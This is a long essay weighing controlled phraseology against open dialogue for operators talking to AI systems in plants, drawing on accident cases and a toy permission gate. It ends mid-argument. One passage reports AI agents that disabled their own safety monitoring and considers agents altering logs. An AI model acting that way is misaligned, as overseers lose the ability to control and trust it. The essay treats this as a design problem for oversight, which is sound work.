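# Should humans and AI systems in safety-critical operations talk in controlled language?

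## What controlled language is and how operators use it

A controlled language is a natural language, most often English, with rules that limit its words, sentence forms or message order to reduce misunderstandings. Ships' crews, train dispatchers, air traffic controllers and plant operators use controlled languages for safety-critical messages. *Human factors* (2025), the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's guidance for high-hazard plants in Western Australia, counts a message as safety-critical if failing to deliver, receive or understand it correctly could lead to a major accident. Such messages include shift handovers, radio calls between the control room and the field, and permits to start dangerous work.

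In ordinary words, a control room operator who wants a valve closed might radio a colleague in the plant, "Can you shut the suction valve once the pump's down?", and the colleague might answer "Yep." In controlled language, the operator says, "Building Operator, this is the Control Room Operator. Instruction. Close cooling water suction valve, Foxtrot two five, after pump Bravo has stopped." The colleague replies, "Understand, close cooling water suction valve, Foxtrot two five, after pump Bravo has stopped," and does not act until the operator adds, "That is correct." The controlled exchange takes 39 words, compared with 11 for the ordinary one. Its format, though not this particular order, comes from the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Communications* (1992), which the department has since archived, except for the word "instruction", which comes from shipping.

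Some of the rules behind the longer version limit which words operators use. The Department of Energy tells operators to say "raise" and "lower" instead of "increase" and "decrease", which sound too much alike. It also tells them to avoid slang and to give a piece of equipment its name as well as its number. Any such rule would exclude "down", because a pump that is down may have stopped, be slowing, or be out of service for repair.

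Other rules fix the form of the message. A controlled order states the receiver, the sender, the action, the equipment and the execution condition (when or under what circumstances to act), in that sequence. Just before the action, the speaker adds a message marker, a word that states the purpose of what follows. The International Maritime Organization (IMO, 2002), the UN's shipping agency, lists eight: instruction, advice, warning, information, question, answer, request and intention. "Can you shut the valve?" is grammatically a question about ability, and putting "instruction" before it keeps the receiver from taking it that way. Speakers also replace letters with code words, because B, D and P are hard to tell apart through noise, and say numbers digit by digit, so 150 is "one five zero".

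A standard phraseology is a set of whole phrases that an industry prescribes for operational speech. The phraseology for US air traffic control has more than 300 fixed sentence patterns with slots to fill, according to *A Survey and Classification of Controlled Natural Languages* (Kuhn, 2015). Controllers switch to ordinary speech, called plain language, when no pattern fits.

Rules can also set who must answer whom and how. In closed-loop communication, the sender gives a message, the receiver repeats it (the readback), and the sender confirms or corrects the repetition. Nuclear plants call this three-way communication. HPOG's *3-Way Communication*, a fact sheet for oil and gas crews, says the sender's confirmation is "often the weak link" because senders assume that the receiver heard them and stop listening. The Department of Energy prefers a verbatim readback but allows paraphrase, while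 HPOG wants receivers to use their own words but repeat equipment names, specific instructions and data verbatim.

The rules for exchanging messages are independent of the rules for wording them. Two people can repeat back and confirm a message in plain language, and a speaker can use perfect phraseology without getting a reply.

### Languages for people and languages for machines

Kuhn's survey covers 100 controlled versions of English, the oldest from 1930. He counts 45 that aim to make text or speech easier for people to understand and 54 that aim at formal representation, which lets a computer work with the content. Only three aim at both. Simplified Technical English, which the aerospace industry uses for its manuals, is designed to help people understand. It has about 60 general rules and a dictionary in which each approved word keeps its approved meaning. A mechanic may find the result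 easier to read, but the rules do not give every sentence a single formal interpretation. Attempto Controlled English does give each sentence a single interpretation, because software translates the sentence, such as "Every continent that is not Antarctica contains at least 2 countries", into one expression of first-order logic.

Seven of the 100 controlled languages are for speaking. Kuhn suspects that speech is harder to control because speakers, unlike writers, can't revise their words or run them through a checker before anyone hears them. Six of these languages are for human listeners, including the air traffic phraseologies and a language for police at the Channel Tunnel. The seventh, Voice Actions, is a set of twelve command patterns for Android phones.

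Air traffic phraseologies sit in the second-lowest of five grades on Kuhn's scale of precision, which measures how far the words alone determine the meaning. They reduce ambiguity for trained people who already know the situation, but an operator who used them with an AI system would not get Attempto's guarantee that each sentence has only one reading. Even in Attempto, that reading may not be the one the writer intended. Boeing's engineers addressed this problem in a language called CPL with software that infers a likely logical meaning, paraphrases it and shows the paraphrase to the writer for correction, which is a written form of closed-loop communication.

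Large language models accept ordinary sentences, so ease of parsing is no longer much of a reason to restrict how people talk. The remaining question is whether the older reason, which concerns communication between people, still holds when one of the speakers is a machine.

### Five kinds of communication failure

The linguist Stephen Cushing, working for NASA in the late 1980s, collected communication errors between pilots and controllers and sorted them into many categories, including ambiguity, similar-sounding call signs, unclear reference, false assumptions, bad readbacks and confusion over numbers. *Verbal Communication Protocols in Safety-Critical System Operations* (Ladkin, 2012) reviews that work and several accidents. Most of the failures Cushing and Ladkin describe fit into five broader kinds, which the valve order can illustrate.

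| Kind of failure | Example | Could restricted wording prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | The field operator hears "D five" where the control room said "B five". | Mostly |
| Wrong referent | The field operator hears every word and closes the suction valve on the neighbouring pump. | Yes, if each valve has a name of its own and the sender uses the right one |
| Wrong meaning or execution condition | The field operator closes the right valve while the pump is still slowing, taking that to be "down". | Often |
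| Different pictures of the situation | The control room counts on a standby pump that the field operator knows to be in pieces. | Rarely |
| Silence | The field operator suspects that the order is a mistake and says nothing. | No, though exchange rules can help |

Mishearing is the easiest communication error to address. ABS Group's *Verification/Repeat-back Not Used* gives the example of an operator in a noisy part of a plant who was told by walkie-talkie to open valve B-2, understood D-2, and caused a process upset. Either saying "Bravo two" or using a readback would probably have prevented the upset.

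Even approved vocabulary can mislead people about referents and meanings. In December 1995 an American Airlines crew approaching Cali, Colombia, at night accepted a route called the ROZO One arrival. In the United States such routes are named after the point where they begin, and the crew seem to have expected this one to begin at the ROZO radio beacon, but it ended there. They asked to fly "direct to ROZO and then do the ROZO arrival", which was impossible, and the controller answered "affirmative". He later explained that he had known the correct answer was no, but thought of pilots as his superiors and did not want to contradict them. When the crew entered ROZO into the flight computer, the autopilot turned towards a different beacon with the same identifier and frequency. The crew noticed too late, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

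Wrong meaning, silence and wrong referent all contributed to that accident, and the ambiguous name was official. Ladkin considers a stricter rule requiring each party to recite the beacons in the order they expect to pass them and say "unknown" for any gap. He thinks this would be formally easy, but is unsure whether such a large change would prevent more accidents than it caused.

People can understand a situation differently even when their messages break no rule. Over Überlingen, in southern Germany, in July 2002, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev airliner to hurry their descent because of traffic at "two o'clock". The traffic was at ten o'clock, where the crew could already see it, so they inferred that there was another aircraft, which did not exist. Their collision-avoidance system had meanwhile advised them to climb and the other aircraft to descend, which the controller did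 not know. Both descended, and they collided. The controller's phrase was legitimate, but he had put the traffic on the wrong side. The crew might have exposed the mistake by saying that they had an aircraft in view at ten o'clock, but a list of approved words does little to make people volunteer such information.

Rules about the exchange handle silence better. If every order requires a readback and every readback a confirmation, a missing reply is noticeable. The Department of Energy warns that without the confirmation, a receiver may take the sender's silence for agreement, and it tells receivers to wait for it. These rules would not, however, have given the Cali controller the confidence to say no.

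Controlled language depends on people following its rules. At Warngau in Bavaria in 1975, two station masters each offered the other a train over the same stretch of single track, and each thought the other had accepted his. The trains collided head-on and 44 people died. German railways had fixed phrases for offering and accepting trains. Ladkin attributes the misunderstanding to the two men taking shortcuts with these phrases, but there is no public transcript to check this against.

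A readback serves what psychologists call grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other "well enough for current purposes" (Clark and Schaefer, 1989, *Contributing to Discourse*). According to Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, a speaker with more to lose will want stronger evidence of understanding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood. The listener may have failed to notice the utterance, noticed it without catching the words, heard it correctly, or understood what the speaker meant. People look for positive evidence of that last state, not just the absence of complaint. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, two people close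 the loop without any rule requiring it. The speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes" and the listener says thanks. However, verbatim repetition is good evidence only of correct hearing. The Cali crew read back "ROZO One arrival" correctly but had the wrong route in mind. Paraphrase gives better evidence of understanding but protects names and numbers less well, so HPOG's mixture of the two seems sensible.

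### Three roles for an AI system, and a measure of oversight

An AI system can take part in such conversations by listening for errors, advising, or taking orders. A listening system monitors what people say to each other and raises an alert when, for example, a readback does not match the order. Cushing proposed such a computer-supported voice interface for aviation, and Ladkin imagined software that would check each spoken message for compliance, consistency and completeness before passing it on. In 2012, before large language models, Ladkin thought even a prototype was a long way off.

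The collision-avoidance systems at Überlingen were an early, simple example of the advising role. They issued commands as English sentences, and the pilots decided what to do. The flight computer at Cali carried out orders. The crew entered a name, the computer selected a beacon, and the aircraft turned. Unlike either device, a present-day language model can hold a conversation, and one system might fill all three roles in a single shift. It could do so in controlled language or in open dialogue, meaning conversation between operator and AI system with no restriction on wording.

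The harm from a misinterpretation depends on the system's role. A listening system that misreads a message misses an error or raises a false alarm, which does limited damage unless people have come to depend on the system. If an advisory system gives bad advice, a human still decides whether to follow it. A system that carries out orders will act on a misread order unless somebody stops it.

Oversight reliability is the share of an AI system's wrong interpretations that the operator detects and corrects before they do harm. If a system misreads 10 orders in 1,000 and the operator corrects 7 of them, oversight reliability is 70%, and 3 misreadings per 1,000 orders get past the operator. In general, the rate that gets past is *m* × (1 − *R*), where *m* is the rate of wrong interpretations and *R* is oversight reliability. If another system misreads only 4 orders in 1,000 but the operator corrects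 just 1 of them, oversight reliability is 25% and the same number get past. A rule about wording can therefore help by making misreadings rarer or easier to catch, but it could also make them rarer and harder to catch.

The definition counts only errors caught before they do harm. The Cali crew noticed and corrected the autopilot's wrong turn, but too late to prevent harm, so their correction does not count. Oversight reliability is also hard to measure in the field. Accident reports record the misreadings that did damage, but those that nobody caught and that happened to do no damage go unrecorded. Complete recordings help, as do experiments in which researchers plant the errors.

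Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran such an experiment on everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or an apartment. In their pilot, 21 people each checked three AI answers. Six spotted the one that broke a requirement in their instructions, and one spotted the one with a factual error. In the main experiment, with 180 people, the assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions (questions to settle what the person meant) before it answered. Those people felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones, and they more often let an error through when it lay in a part of the decision that a question had touched on. Because the researchers had chosen the errors in advance, the questions could not make the assistant more accurate, as they might in real use, so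 the experiment isolates their effect on the person checking. The participants had little at stake and no training in closed-loop communication, so trained operators might show a smaller effect, or none.

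## The case for controlled language between operators and AI

Supporters of controlled language can make four arguments for using it with AI systems. Reserved words remove known ambiguities, engineers can check a finite set of messages mechanically, explicit messages record who authorised what, and structured instructions may make AI systems behave more consistently. The evidence for reserved words comes entirely from human speech, and the evidence for consistency comes from software prompts and specifications. The evidence for mechanical checking and record-keeping comes from both people and machines.

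### Reserved words

On 27 March 1977, KLM and Pan Am Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. A departing crew needs a route clearance for the path to fly and a separate take-off clearance to start rolling. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* gives a timed transcript. KLM's co-pilot radioed that the aircraft was "ready for takeoff" and waiting for its route clearance. The controller gave him the route, which included a "right turn after takeoff". The co-pilot read it back and added that they were "now at takeoff", while the captain was already opening the throttles. The controller answered "Okay" and, two seconds later, "Stand by for takeoff ... I will call you." At the same moment, the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway, and the two transmissions interfered with each other. The aircraft collided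 29 seconds after the "Okay".

Cushing, in *Fatal Words*, blames the Tenerife collision on two readings of "at takeoff". The KLM co-pilot meant that the aircraft was taking off, but the controller understood him to mean that it was waiting on the runway. When the Spanish, American and Dutch investigators first played the tower recording together, hardly any realised that the co-pilot was announcing takeoff.

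This is the most instructive part of the accident for oversight. According to the FAA, the KLM crew had mistaken a route clearance for a take-off clearance. The controller, the one person whose job was to catch that mistake, heard evidence of it in the readback but missed it because the same words also had a harmless meaning.

Aviation authorities later restricted the use of the word "takeoff". Controllers now say it only to give or cancel a takeoff clearance, and everyone says "departure" at other times, according to *Tenerife 1977*, a history of the accident on the aviation website Aero Corner. This keeps the word out of route clearances. If a crew talk about "takeoff" without a takeoff clearance, the controller can also hear that they are breaking a rule.

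ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, changed "affirmative" to "affirm" because "affirmative" and "negative" have the same ending, according to *Subtle Changes That Could Go Unnoticed*, by Malta's air accident investigation bureau (BAAI). A listener who misses the start of the word because of noise can mistake yes for no.

The same device could work with an AI system that takes orders. A plant could reserve "execute" for orders the system should carry out now. An operator who thinks aloud, "We could close Foxtrot two five next," would then not be giving an order. If the system answered "executing" when nobody had said "execute," the operator could tell that it had misunderstood. This works only if the system gives the word its reserved meaning, which needs to be tested separately.

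One objection is that wording was not the main cause at Tenerife. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation concluded in the *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978) that the fundamental cause was the captain's conduct. He took off without clearance, did not obey the instruction to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported being on the runway, and dismissed his flight engineer's doubt. The report lists "inadequate language" among the contributing factors, along with the weather and the captain's worry about exceeding his legal duty hours. In *Runway Incursion .... Tenerife 40th Anniversary*, Ladkin (2017) reports a retired controller's view that the crossed transmissions were the key factor, and finds it intuitively right. An engineer designed a device to prevent crossed transmissions, but airlines opposed it because of the cost.

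Supporters can reply that a rule about one word costs far less than new radios, and that it would have taken effect before the transmissions crossed. The Spanish investigators recommended keeping "take-off" out of route clearances. That seems enough to justify the rule, although nobody can know whether it would have stopped this captain.

A second objection is that people drift away from prescribed phrases. *Putting It Into Words* (Werfelman, 2012) reports on a survey of 2,070 airline pilots and 568 controllers by IATA, the airlines' trade association. Forty-four percent of the pilots encountered non-standard phraseology at least once on every flight, and 42% never reported it. Pilots also pointed out that standard wording can be misheard, since "cleared to seven thousand" can sound like "cleared two-seven thousand". According to Ladkin, people drift because shortened phrases save time every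 day and very rarely cause an accident, so each speaker has a good reason to use them.

An AI system might be better than a human listener at enforcing controlled language, because software can reject a non-standard order before the system acts on it. A pilot who hears a controller use slang can hardly help understanding it. But this strictness would be a nuisance, or worse, when a hurried operator gets a phrase slightly wrong.

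### A finite set of messages

Ladkin defines an agent as any object that exhibits behaviour, and a system as a collection of agents that behave jointly. Pilots, controllers and collision-avoidance computers are all agents. He describes what each agent knows by giving values to a short list of parameters. For the Überlingen collision, the list includes each aircraft's position and altitude, whether the avoidance computers have issued an instruction, and whether there is a third aircraft. He compares five agents (the controller, two crews and two computers) and finds that each has a different set of values.

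Ladkin derives two design conditions from such cases. The agents must have compatible pictures of the situation, and every agent that needs a parameter must have its true value. When there are few parameters and few kinds of message, engineers can list every combination and look for those that break either condition.

On German railway lines without signals, train drivers and a controller exchange four types of message: request for clearance, clearance, refusal and notice of arrival. Bernd Sieker started from the requirement that only one train may occupy a section of track, apart from trains moving slowly enough to stop for whatever the driver sees. He then derived the whole exchange in small steps and proved that each step preserved the one before. A colleague, Phil Thornley, turned the result into a program and proved that the program matched it. Sieker also found that the protocol in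 German law did not define what to do in every possible situation, and he added the missing actions, which were mostly obvious.

A toy language for an AI system that operates valves shows how such checks work. Every message is one of five words followed by an action and a valve, as in "permit, close, Foxtrot two five". The AI system sends "request" and "done", and the operator sends "permit", "refuse" and "cancel". A gate, which is an ordinary program, sits between the AI system and the valves and tracks the state of each action on each valve. It lets the AI system move a valve only while that action is in the "permitted" state.

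| State of the action | request | permit | refuse | done | cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | becomes requested | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Requested | reject | becomes permitted | becomes idle | reject | reject |
| Permitted | reject | reject | reject | becomes idle | becomes idle |

"Reject" means the gate ignores the message and alerts the operator. A plant with 40 valves, each of which can open or close, has 5 × 2 × 40 = 400 possible messages. Engineers can test every message in all three states, which makes 1,200 cases.

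The table has an entry in every cell, so it has no gaps like those Sieker found. The state changes to "permitted" only when an operator's "permit" follows a request for the same action on the same valve, so the AI system cannot move a valve without an operator's permission. After "done", the system needs a new permission.

The check also reveals a mistake in the design. Opening and closing the same valve are separate actions with three states each, which makes nine combinations, and in one of them the operator has permitted both. Four messages lead to this state: request open, request close, permit open, permit close. To prevent it, the gate must reject "permit" while the opposite action is permitted. A second check then finds that eight combinations can occur, none of them contradictory. Sieker's protocol similarly forbids clearing a second train into a section while another train holds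 a clearance for it.

None of this is possible if the operator may say, "Go ahead with that one, but leave the other until the pressure settles." Engineers cannot list every such sentence, and whether this one permits closing Foxtrot two five depends on the conversation before it. They could test ten thousand sentences and estimate an error rate, but they could not rule out an error on the next one. In the toy language, the guarantee holds even if the AI system misinterprets every message, because the gate blocks any valve command that lacks a matching permission.

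The toy language has no execution conditions, so it can't express "after pump Bravo has stopped". Garanina, Zyubin and Anureev (2025), in *Developing controlled natural language for formal specification patterns using AI assistants*, show one way to include timing and still give each sentence a formal meaning. They start from a sentence with six slots, which cover such things as the triggering event, the required reaction and the permitted delay. Each slot can be always true, always false or variable, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and these reduce to 32 basic ones. Each sentence pattern comes with a logical formula. The simplest is "After 'trigger', 'reaction' must occur", with the formula

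G (trigger → reaction),

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if ... then".

Like Attempto, this approach can give a sentence a single meaning that isn't the one the writer intended. In the researchers' example, a hand dryer that is on will continue to operate if hands are under it. With the values they give for the slots, the formula amounts to "whenever hands are present and the dryer is on, the dryer is on". Every dryer satisfies that, even one that cuts out after a second. Spoken messages can also be correct in form but false. The Cali controller who said "affirmative" when he knew the answer was no would have been just as wrong if he had said "affirm". In the toy language, an AI system that confuses two valves will request the wrong one in a correctly formed message.

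Supporters can reply that a fixed form makes it easier to see when the AI system has picked the wrong valve, because the operator has only an action and a valve name to check. This is plausible, but an operator who has approved a hundred correct requests may approve the next one out of habit. If that happened often, the grammar would still prevent unauthorised actions, but it would not help operators catch a wrong valve.

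Real industries also need more than five messages. Cushing wrote a formal grammar for talk between pilots and controllers, but according to Ladkin, two later researchers found that it allowed some inappropriate phrases and excluded others in official use. They wrote a simpler and more accurate one. In a small collection of accident transcripts, other researchers could match only about 80–90% of spoken phrases to a single formal equivalent. Train dispatching was easier because dispatchers have less to talk about. A plant could therefore begin with controlled language for a few dangerous actions and leave other talk unrestricted.

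### A record of who authorised what

In the toy language, every permission leaves a log line with the time, operator, action and valve. An investigator or a program can search for that line to find out whether anyone authorised a valve movement. A transcript of open dialogue may be just as complete, but somebody has to interpret it. The Tenerife recording preserved the controller's "Okay", which could mean that he had heard the message or that he agreed to it. Aviation has separate words for these two meanings. BAAI explains that "roger" means only that the listener has received the message, while "wilco" means that the pilot will comply.

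ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its AI agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. An explicit permission word should prevent this kind of mistake. If only a message beginning with "permit" can authorise a change to a safety system, an instruction about something else cannot authorise one, however the agent reads it.

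However, an agent that can switch off its monitoring might also ignore a rule about words or change the log. A log that people read after the event also comes too late to make oversight more reliable. The answer to both objections is to have the gate check for permission before it allows the action, and to keep the gate and the log where the AI system can't alter them. The gate then provides most of the protection. Controlled language simplifies the gate's check, because the gate only has to look for a fixed message rather than interpret what an operator meant.

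Operators who are tired of granting permissions one at a time may also get around the rule by granting a broad one. The log will then record authority that nobody consciously gave for a particular act. Designers can prevent this by leaving broad permissions out of the language, but operators then have more messages to deal with. The OpenAI cases show that AI agents make mistakes about permission, but we can't tell from them whether a reserved word would have prevented those mistakes or whether operators would put up with using it.

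### Structured instructions for AI systems

The argument about consistency concerns written prompts, the instructions that people give to language models. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompt Engineering Meets Software Engineering*, designed a controlled language for them called CNL-P. A CNL-P prompt has up to five parts:

- The persona states the role that the AI system should play.
- The constraints state its limits.
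- The types define which values a piece of information may take.
- The variables name the pieces of information and assign each a type.
- The worker lists the inputs, the outputs and a series of numbered commands.

Commands run in sequence or only when an "if" condition is met. Each command makes the system carry out an instruction, call another program, request something from the user or display a message. Fixed labels mark where each part begins and ends.

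In Xing and colleagues' example of a fitness assistant, the writer declares that a workout type can be strength, cardio, flexibility or balance. One command prompts the user to choose a type, and the next passes the choice to a program that plans diets. A plant engineer could declare a variable that accepts only the names of existing valves. They place CNL-P in the middle of Kuhn's five grades of precision, one grade above the air traffic phraseologies.

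The researchers expected CNL-P to produce better and more consistent answers. To see whether models could follow it, they gave five language models from 2024 six classification tasks with 50 items each, including legal questions and probability problems. The instructions came in plain English, in CNL-P and in two looser templates. The models were about as accurate with CNL-P as with plain English, so they could follow the notation without any training in it. The experiment did not measure whether a model gives the same answer when someone repeats the instruction, so whether CNL-P makes answers more consistent remains open.

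The results for error checking look stronger. Xing and colleagues built a program that checks CNL-P prompts for mistakes, and tested it on 47 cases. In one, a user's region was "JP" although the rules allowed only five other country codes. The checker got all 47 right and raised no false alarms. GPT-4o, working directly from the prompts, got 76.6% right, repeatedly missed the "JP" mistake and reported some errors that weren't there. The researchers based the mistakes on CNL-P's own rules, which favoured the checker, and a current language model would probably miss fewer. The checker also uses a language model to work out the structure of the commands, so it lacks the sort of guarantee that Sieker's proofs provide.

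CNL-P also leaves much of the old ambiguity, because the text inside a command is ordinary English. "Shut the suction valve once the pump's down" would be a valid command, even though "down" is still unclear. Some operators may find CNL-P hard to read. When six people rated converted prompts, the four with programming experience clearly preferred CNL-P to the two templates, but the two without programming experience marked it down for readability because they needed time to understand the types and variables. Many plant operators would have no programming experience either.

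Software engineers have longer experience with controlled languages for requirements, the statements of what a system must do. *Controlled Natural Language for Requirements Specification* (Darif, El Boussaidi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of such languages published between 2000 and 2024. A quarter of the studies reported no validation, 35% offered only worked examples, 16% used academic case studies and 24% used industrial ones. Only 21 of the 133 reported that anyone in industry had adopted the language. In 83% of the studies, the language fixed the form of the sentence but did not control which terms filled the gaps. A plant that did the same would prescribe "close ... after ..." without standardizing the names of the valves.

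Although validation of these languages is weak, some of the research that Darif and colleagues cite is encouraging. One comparison of five well-known templates found that four improved the quality of requirements, particularly their completeness. Another study, with 107 participants, found that a catalogue of templates led to clearer and more complete requirements without taking more time. But those researchers were judging documents that people had time to write and revise, whereas an operator checking an AI system's interpretation of an order may have only seconds.

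## The case for open dialogue

People in conversation check whether they are being understood and try something else when they aren't. Researchers who study conversation, some linguists who work with seafarers and some designers of conversational assistants think that restricted wording interferes with this. In their view, it takes away the words people need to deal with an unforeseen event, express a doubt, disagree or clear up a misunderstanding.

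### What counts as evidence of understanding

Clark and Brennan argue that a speaker has not succeeded in asking a question until the listener has shown that they understood it. In one of their recordings, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband "have a j- car". She checks by saying "have a car?", and after he says "yeah", she answers "no". By the same reasoning, an operator who has said the right words has not given an order until the listener has shown that they understood it.

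A listener can acknowledge a question with "uh huh", as a radio operator might with "roger". By passing up the chance to ask for a correction, she implies that she thinks she has understood. But a listener who has misunderstood without realising it will say "uh huh" just as readily. A relevant reply, such as an answer, shows more about how she understood the question. In a Marx Brothers scene that Clark and Brennan quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is very ticklish. She sees at once that he has misunderstood and asks where he lives. She would not have noticed the mistake if he had only said "roger".

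Researchers disagree about which responses best show that a listener has understood. Clark and Schaefer rank verbatim repetition highest, followed by paraphrase, then acknowledgement, with a relevant next turn slightly below that. In *On Clark and Schaefer's Contribution Model and its applicability to Human-Computer Collaboration*, Traum finds little support for this order. He ranks paraphrase above repetition because people can repeat words they have not understood. He also points out that a next turn may show "mere obliviousness" if the listener would have said the same thing without hearing the speaker.

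The disagreement is easier to settle by asking how often a listener who had misunderstood would give the same reply. Suppose that an AI system misunderstands 5% of orders and answers "roger" to all of them. After hearing "roger", the operator should still think there is a 5% chance of a misunderstanding. Now suppose that the system must paraphrase each order, that it always paraphrases correctly when it has understood, and that it produces an acceptable paraphrase one time in five when it has not. After an acceptable paraphrase, the chance of a misunderstanding is

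(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.01,

or about 1%. If the operator notices every bad paraphrase and corrects it in time, oversight reliability is 80%. With "roger" alone it is zero.

The next action can be even better evidence of understanding, but in a plant, an action that reveals a misunderstanding may also cause damage. For example, an AI system might start to close the wrong valve. It should first highlight the valve on the operator's screen, much as people point at an object and ask, "You mean this one?"

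So far, this is an argument against bare acknowledgements, and supporters of controlled language can accept it. HPOG already asks receivers, in its fact sheet, to use their own words. But if a strict phraseology has only one approved phrase for each meaning, receivers can't paraphrase and can only repeat the phrase, as the Cali crew did.

Clark and Brennan also observe that people change how they check understanding to suit the content. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back verbatim more than 70% of the time, although no rule told them to. Speakers use other methods for objects that are hard to identify. An expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump compared the spout to the tip of an oil can, waited for an "okay", and only then said where to put it. People who can choose their own wording can be as strict as a phrasebook about numbers and looser about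 the rest, whereas a fixed form imposes one method on everything.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

People who write a phrase list have to guess what others will need to say. The IMO issued its first standard vocabulary for ships in 1977 and amended it in 1985, but it could not keep pace with changes in seafaring, according to *Miscommunication in Maritime Contexts* (Ziegler, 2023), a review for a citizens' council in Alaska. Its successor, from 2001, has more than 3,000 phrases. Supporters can fairly say that the list was improved, but the improvement took years, and people in an emergency that the list doesn't cover need to communicate immediately.

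Real radio traffic goes beyond the prescribed exchanges. Pan, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Navigating the talk at sea*, analysed 869 recordings of radio conversations between ships and the traffic service of a large Chinese port. In one, a crew reported that their ship was about to pass a reporting line on its way to an anchorage, but did not say which shipping channel it would use. The traffic officer asked whether it would be a particular channel. The crew replied with the channel and explained why they wanted to anchor temporarily, and the officer told them to apply on a different radio frequency. A better reporting form could have included a space for the channel, but it is harder to provide one for every reason a crew might give.

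Even aviation, with its strict phraseology, does not rely on standard phrases alone. Matthews and Albritton explain in *Language Analysis* (2014) that pilots and controllers on international flights must pass a test of spoken English that covers common work-related topics. They also cite research that describes problem-solving talk as how airline crews manage threats and errors. An AI system that reported an odd combination of readings would be taking part in this kind of talk.

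### Doubt and disagreement

Maritime linguists also complain that phrasebooks miss the social causes of communication failures. One seafarer told interviewers that his captain often misunderstood him and told him to shut up, so he had learned to keep quiet. Japanese traffic officers reported that some crews "say 'OK' even when they apparently do not understand us". Ziegler, who collects these accounts, also describes how the cargo ship Bright Field lost engine power before it struck the New Orleans riverfront. When the American pilot asked whether the engine was working again, the Chinese master answered "yes", although it was not. Ziegler attributes this answer to the master's deference towards someone he saw as his superior.

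These cases are good evidence that giving people approved words does not get them to speak up. The master of the Bright Field, for example, did not say "no", although the word is on every approved list. The cases are only weak evidence that letting people speak freely would solve the problem.

The argument may apply better to an AI system, which has no career to protect, although only experiments can show whether it speaks up in practice. Any doubt it has may be specific. It might know which valve the operator means but not whether to close it before or after the pump stops. It might accept the order but distrust the sensor the order relies on. If it can answer only "yes", "no", "unable" or "say again", the operator has to guess what the trouble is.

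### Saying it another way

When a listener has taken a word in the wrong sense, hearing it again rarely helps. In a conversation that Clark and Schaefer analyse, one speaker asks "who evaluates the property" and the other answers that the building society's surveyor does. The first speaker says, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market". The speaker cleared up the misunderstanding by rewording the question without "evaluates", which a phraseology that prescribed that word would not have allowed.

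The same could happen with an AI system. A language model that has taken "down" to mean "slowing" will probably do so again if the operator repeats the order in the same context. The wording "after the pump has stopped turning" gives the model new information about what the operator means.

How much this matters depends on how often people misunderstand a message rather than mishear it. On the radio they often mishear it, and repeating it works. Boström (2021), in *Other-initiated repair as an indicator of critical communication in ship-to-ship interaction*, studied talk between vessels during icebreaking. More than half of the requests for clarification did not specify the problem, and the usual response was to repeat all or part of the message. Such general requests also work in ordinary conversation. Haakana, Kurhila and colleagues, in *Extending Sequences of Other-initiated Repair in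 Finnish Conversation*, examined 458 requests for clarification and found that a general "what?" typically resolved the problem in one round, as did offering an interpretation for the speaker to confirm.

At the Chinese port, the ships' crews mostly asked for repetition, while the traffic officers, who had to decide what each ship should do, asked about particular points. One officer gave a crew a choice of descriptions of their movement. The crew chose neither and repeated their position and course, which told the officer that they were inbound. A program that accepted only the listed answers would have rejected that reply, even though it was good enough for the officer. An AI system that takes orders needs to work out what the speaker means, as the officer did, so asking for repetition would help it less than it helps a crew with a bad radio.

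### A listener that can adapt

Shipping uses a restricted form of English largely because many listeners know little English. According to Ziegler, nearly 90% of crews are multinational. One Japanese traffic officer complained that native speakers "use expressions that are intelligible only in their community". A language model can interpret most of those expressions, so people speaking to one have less need to adapt their English.

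This could help an operator who has forgotten a valve's number. The operator could describe the valve, much as the expert described the spout, and the AI system could reply with the number for the operator to confirm. The two might also settle on a shorter name. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people and AI systems converged on shared ways of referring to objects as they talked. It also warns that a model may repeat a person's term because it tends to repeat words, without any shared understanding of the term.

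The argument also applies only to what the operator says to the AI system. The operator has to understand what the system says too, and an operator with limited English still needs simple, predictable wording. Moreover, a model that accepts any sentence may still misinterpret it.

### An order based on a false belief

Suppose a plant has two cooling water pumps, Alpha and Bravo, and runs one at a time. The previous shift switched from Alpha to Bravo an hour ago, but the operator believes Alpha is still running. Bravo has a leaking seal, so the operator tells the AI system to close Foxtrot two five, Bravo's suction valve, to isolate the pump for repair. That would cut off water to the running pump, which could wreck it and leave the plant without cooling.

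Suppose an AI system can detect which pump is running but has no information about a leak, and it must choose its replies from a fixed list. If the list has no phrase for "your order assumes something untrue", the system cannot tell the operator what is wrong.

| Reply on the list | What the operator would probably do |
|---|---|
| A readback of the order | Confirm it, because the readback is correct |
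| "Say again" | Repeat the order |
| "Unable" | Suspect a stuck valve and perhaps send someone to close it by hand |

The readback fails even though everyone follows the rules. The system has received the order correctly and identified the valve the operator means. The mistake is in a belief that isn't stated in the order, so repeating the order can't reveal it.

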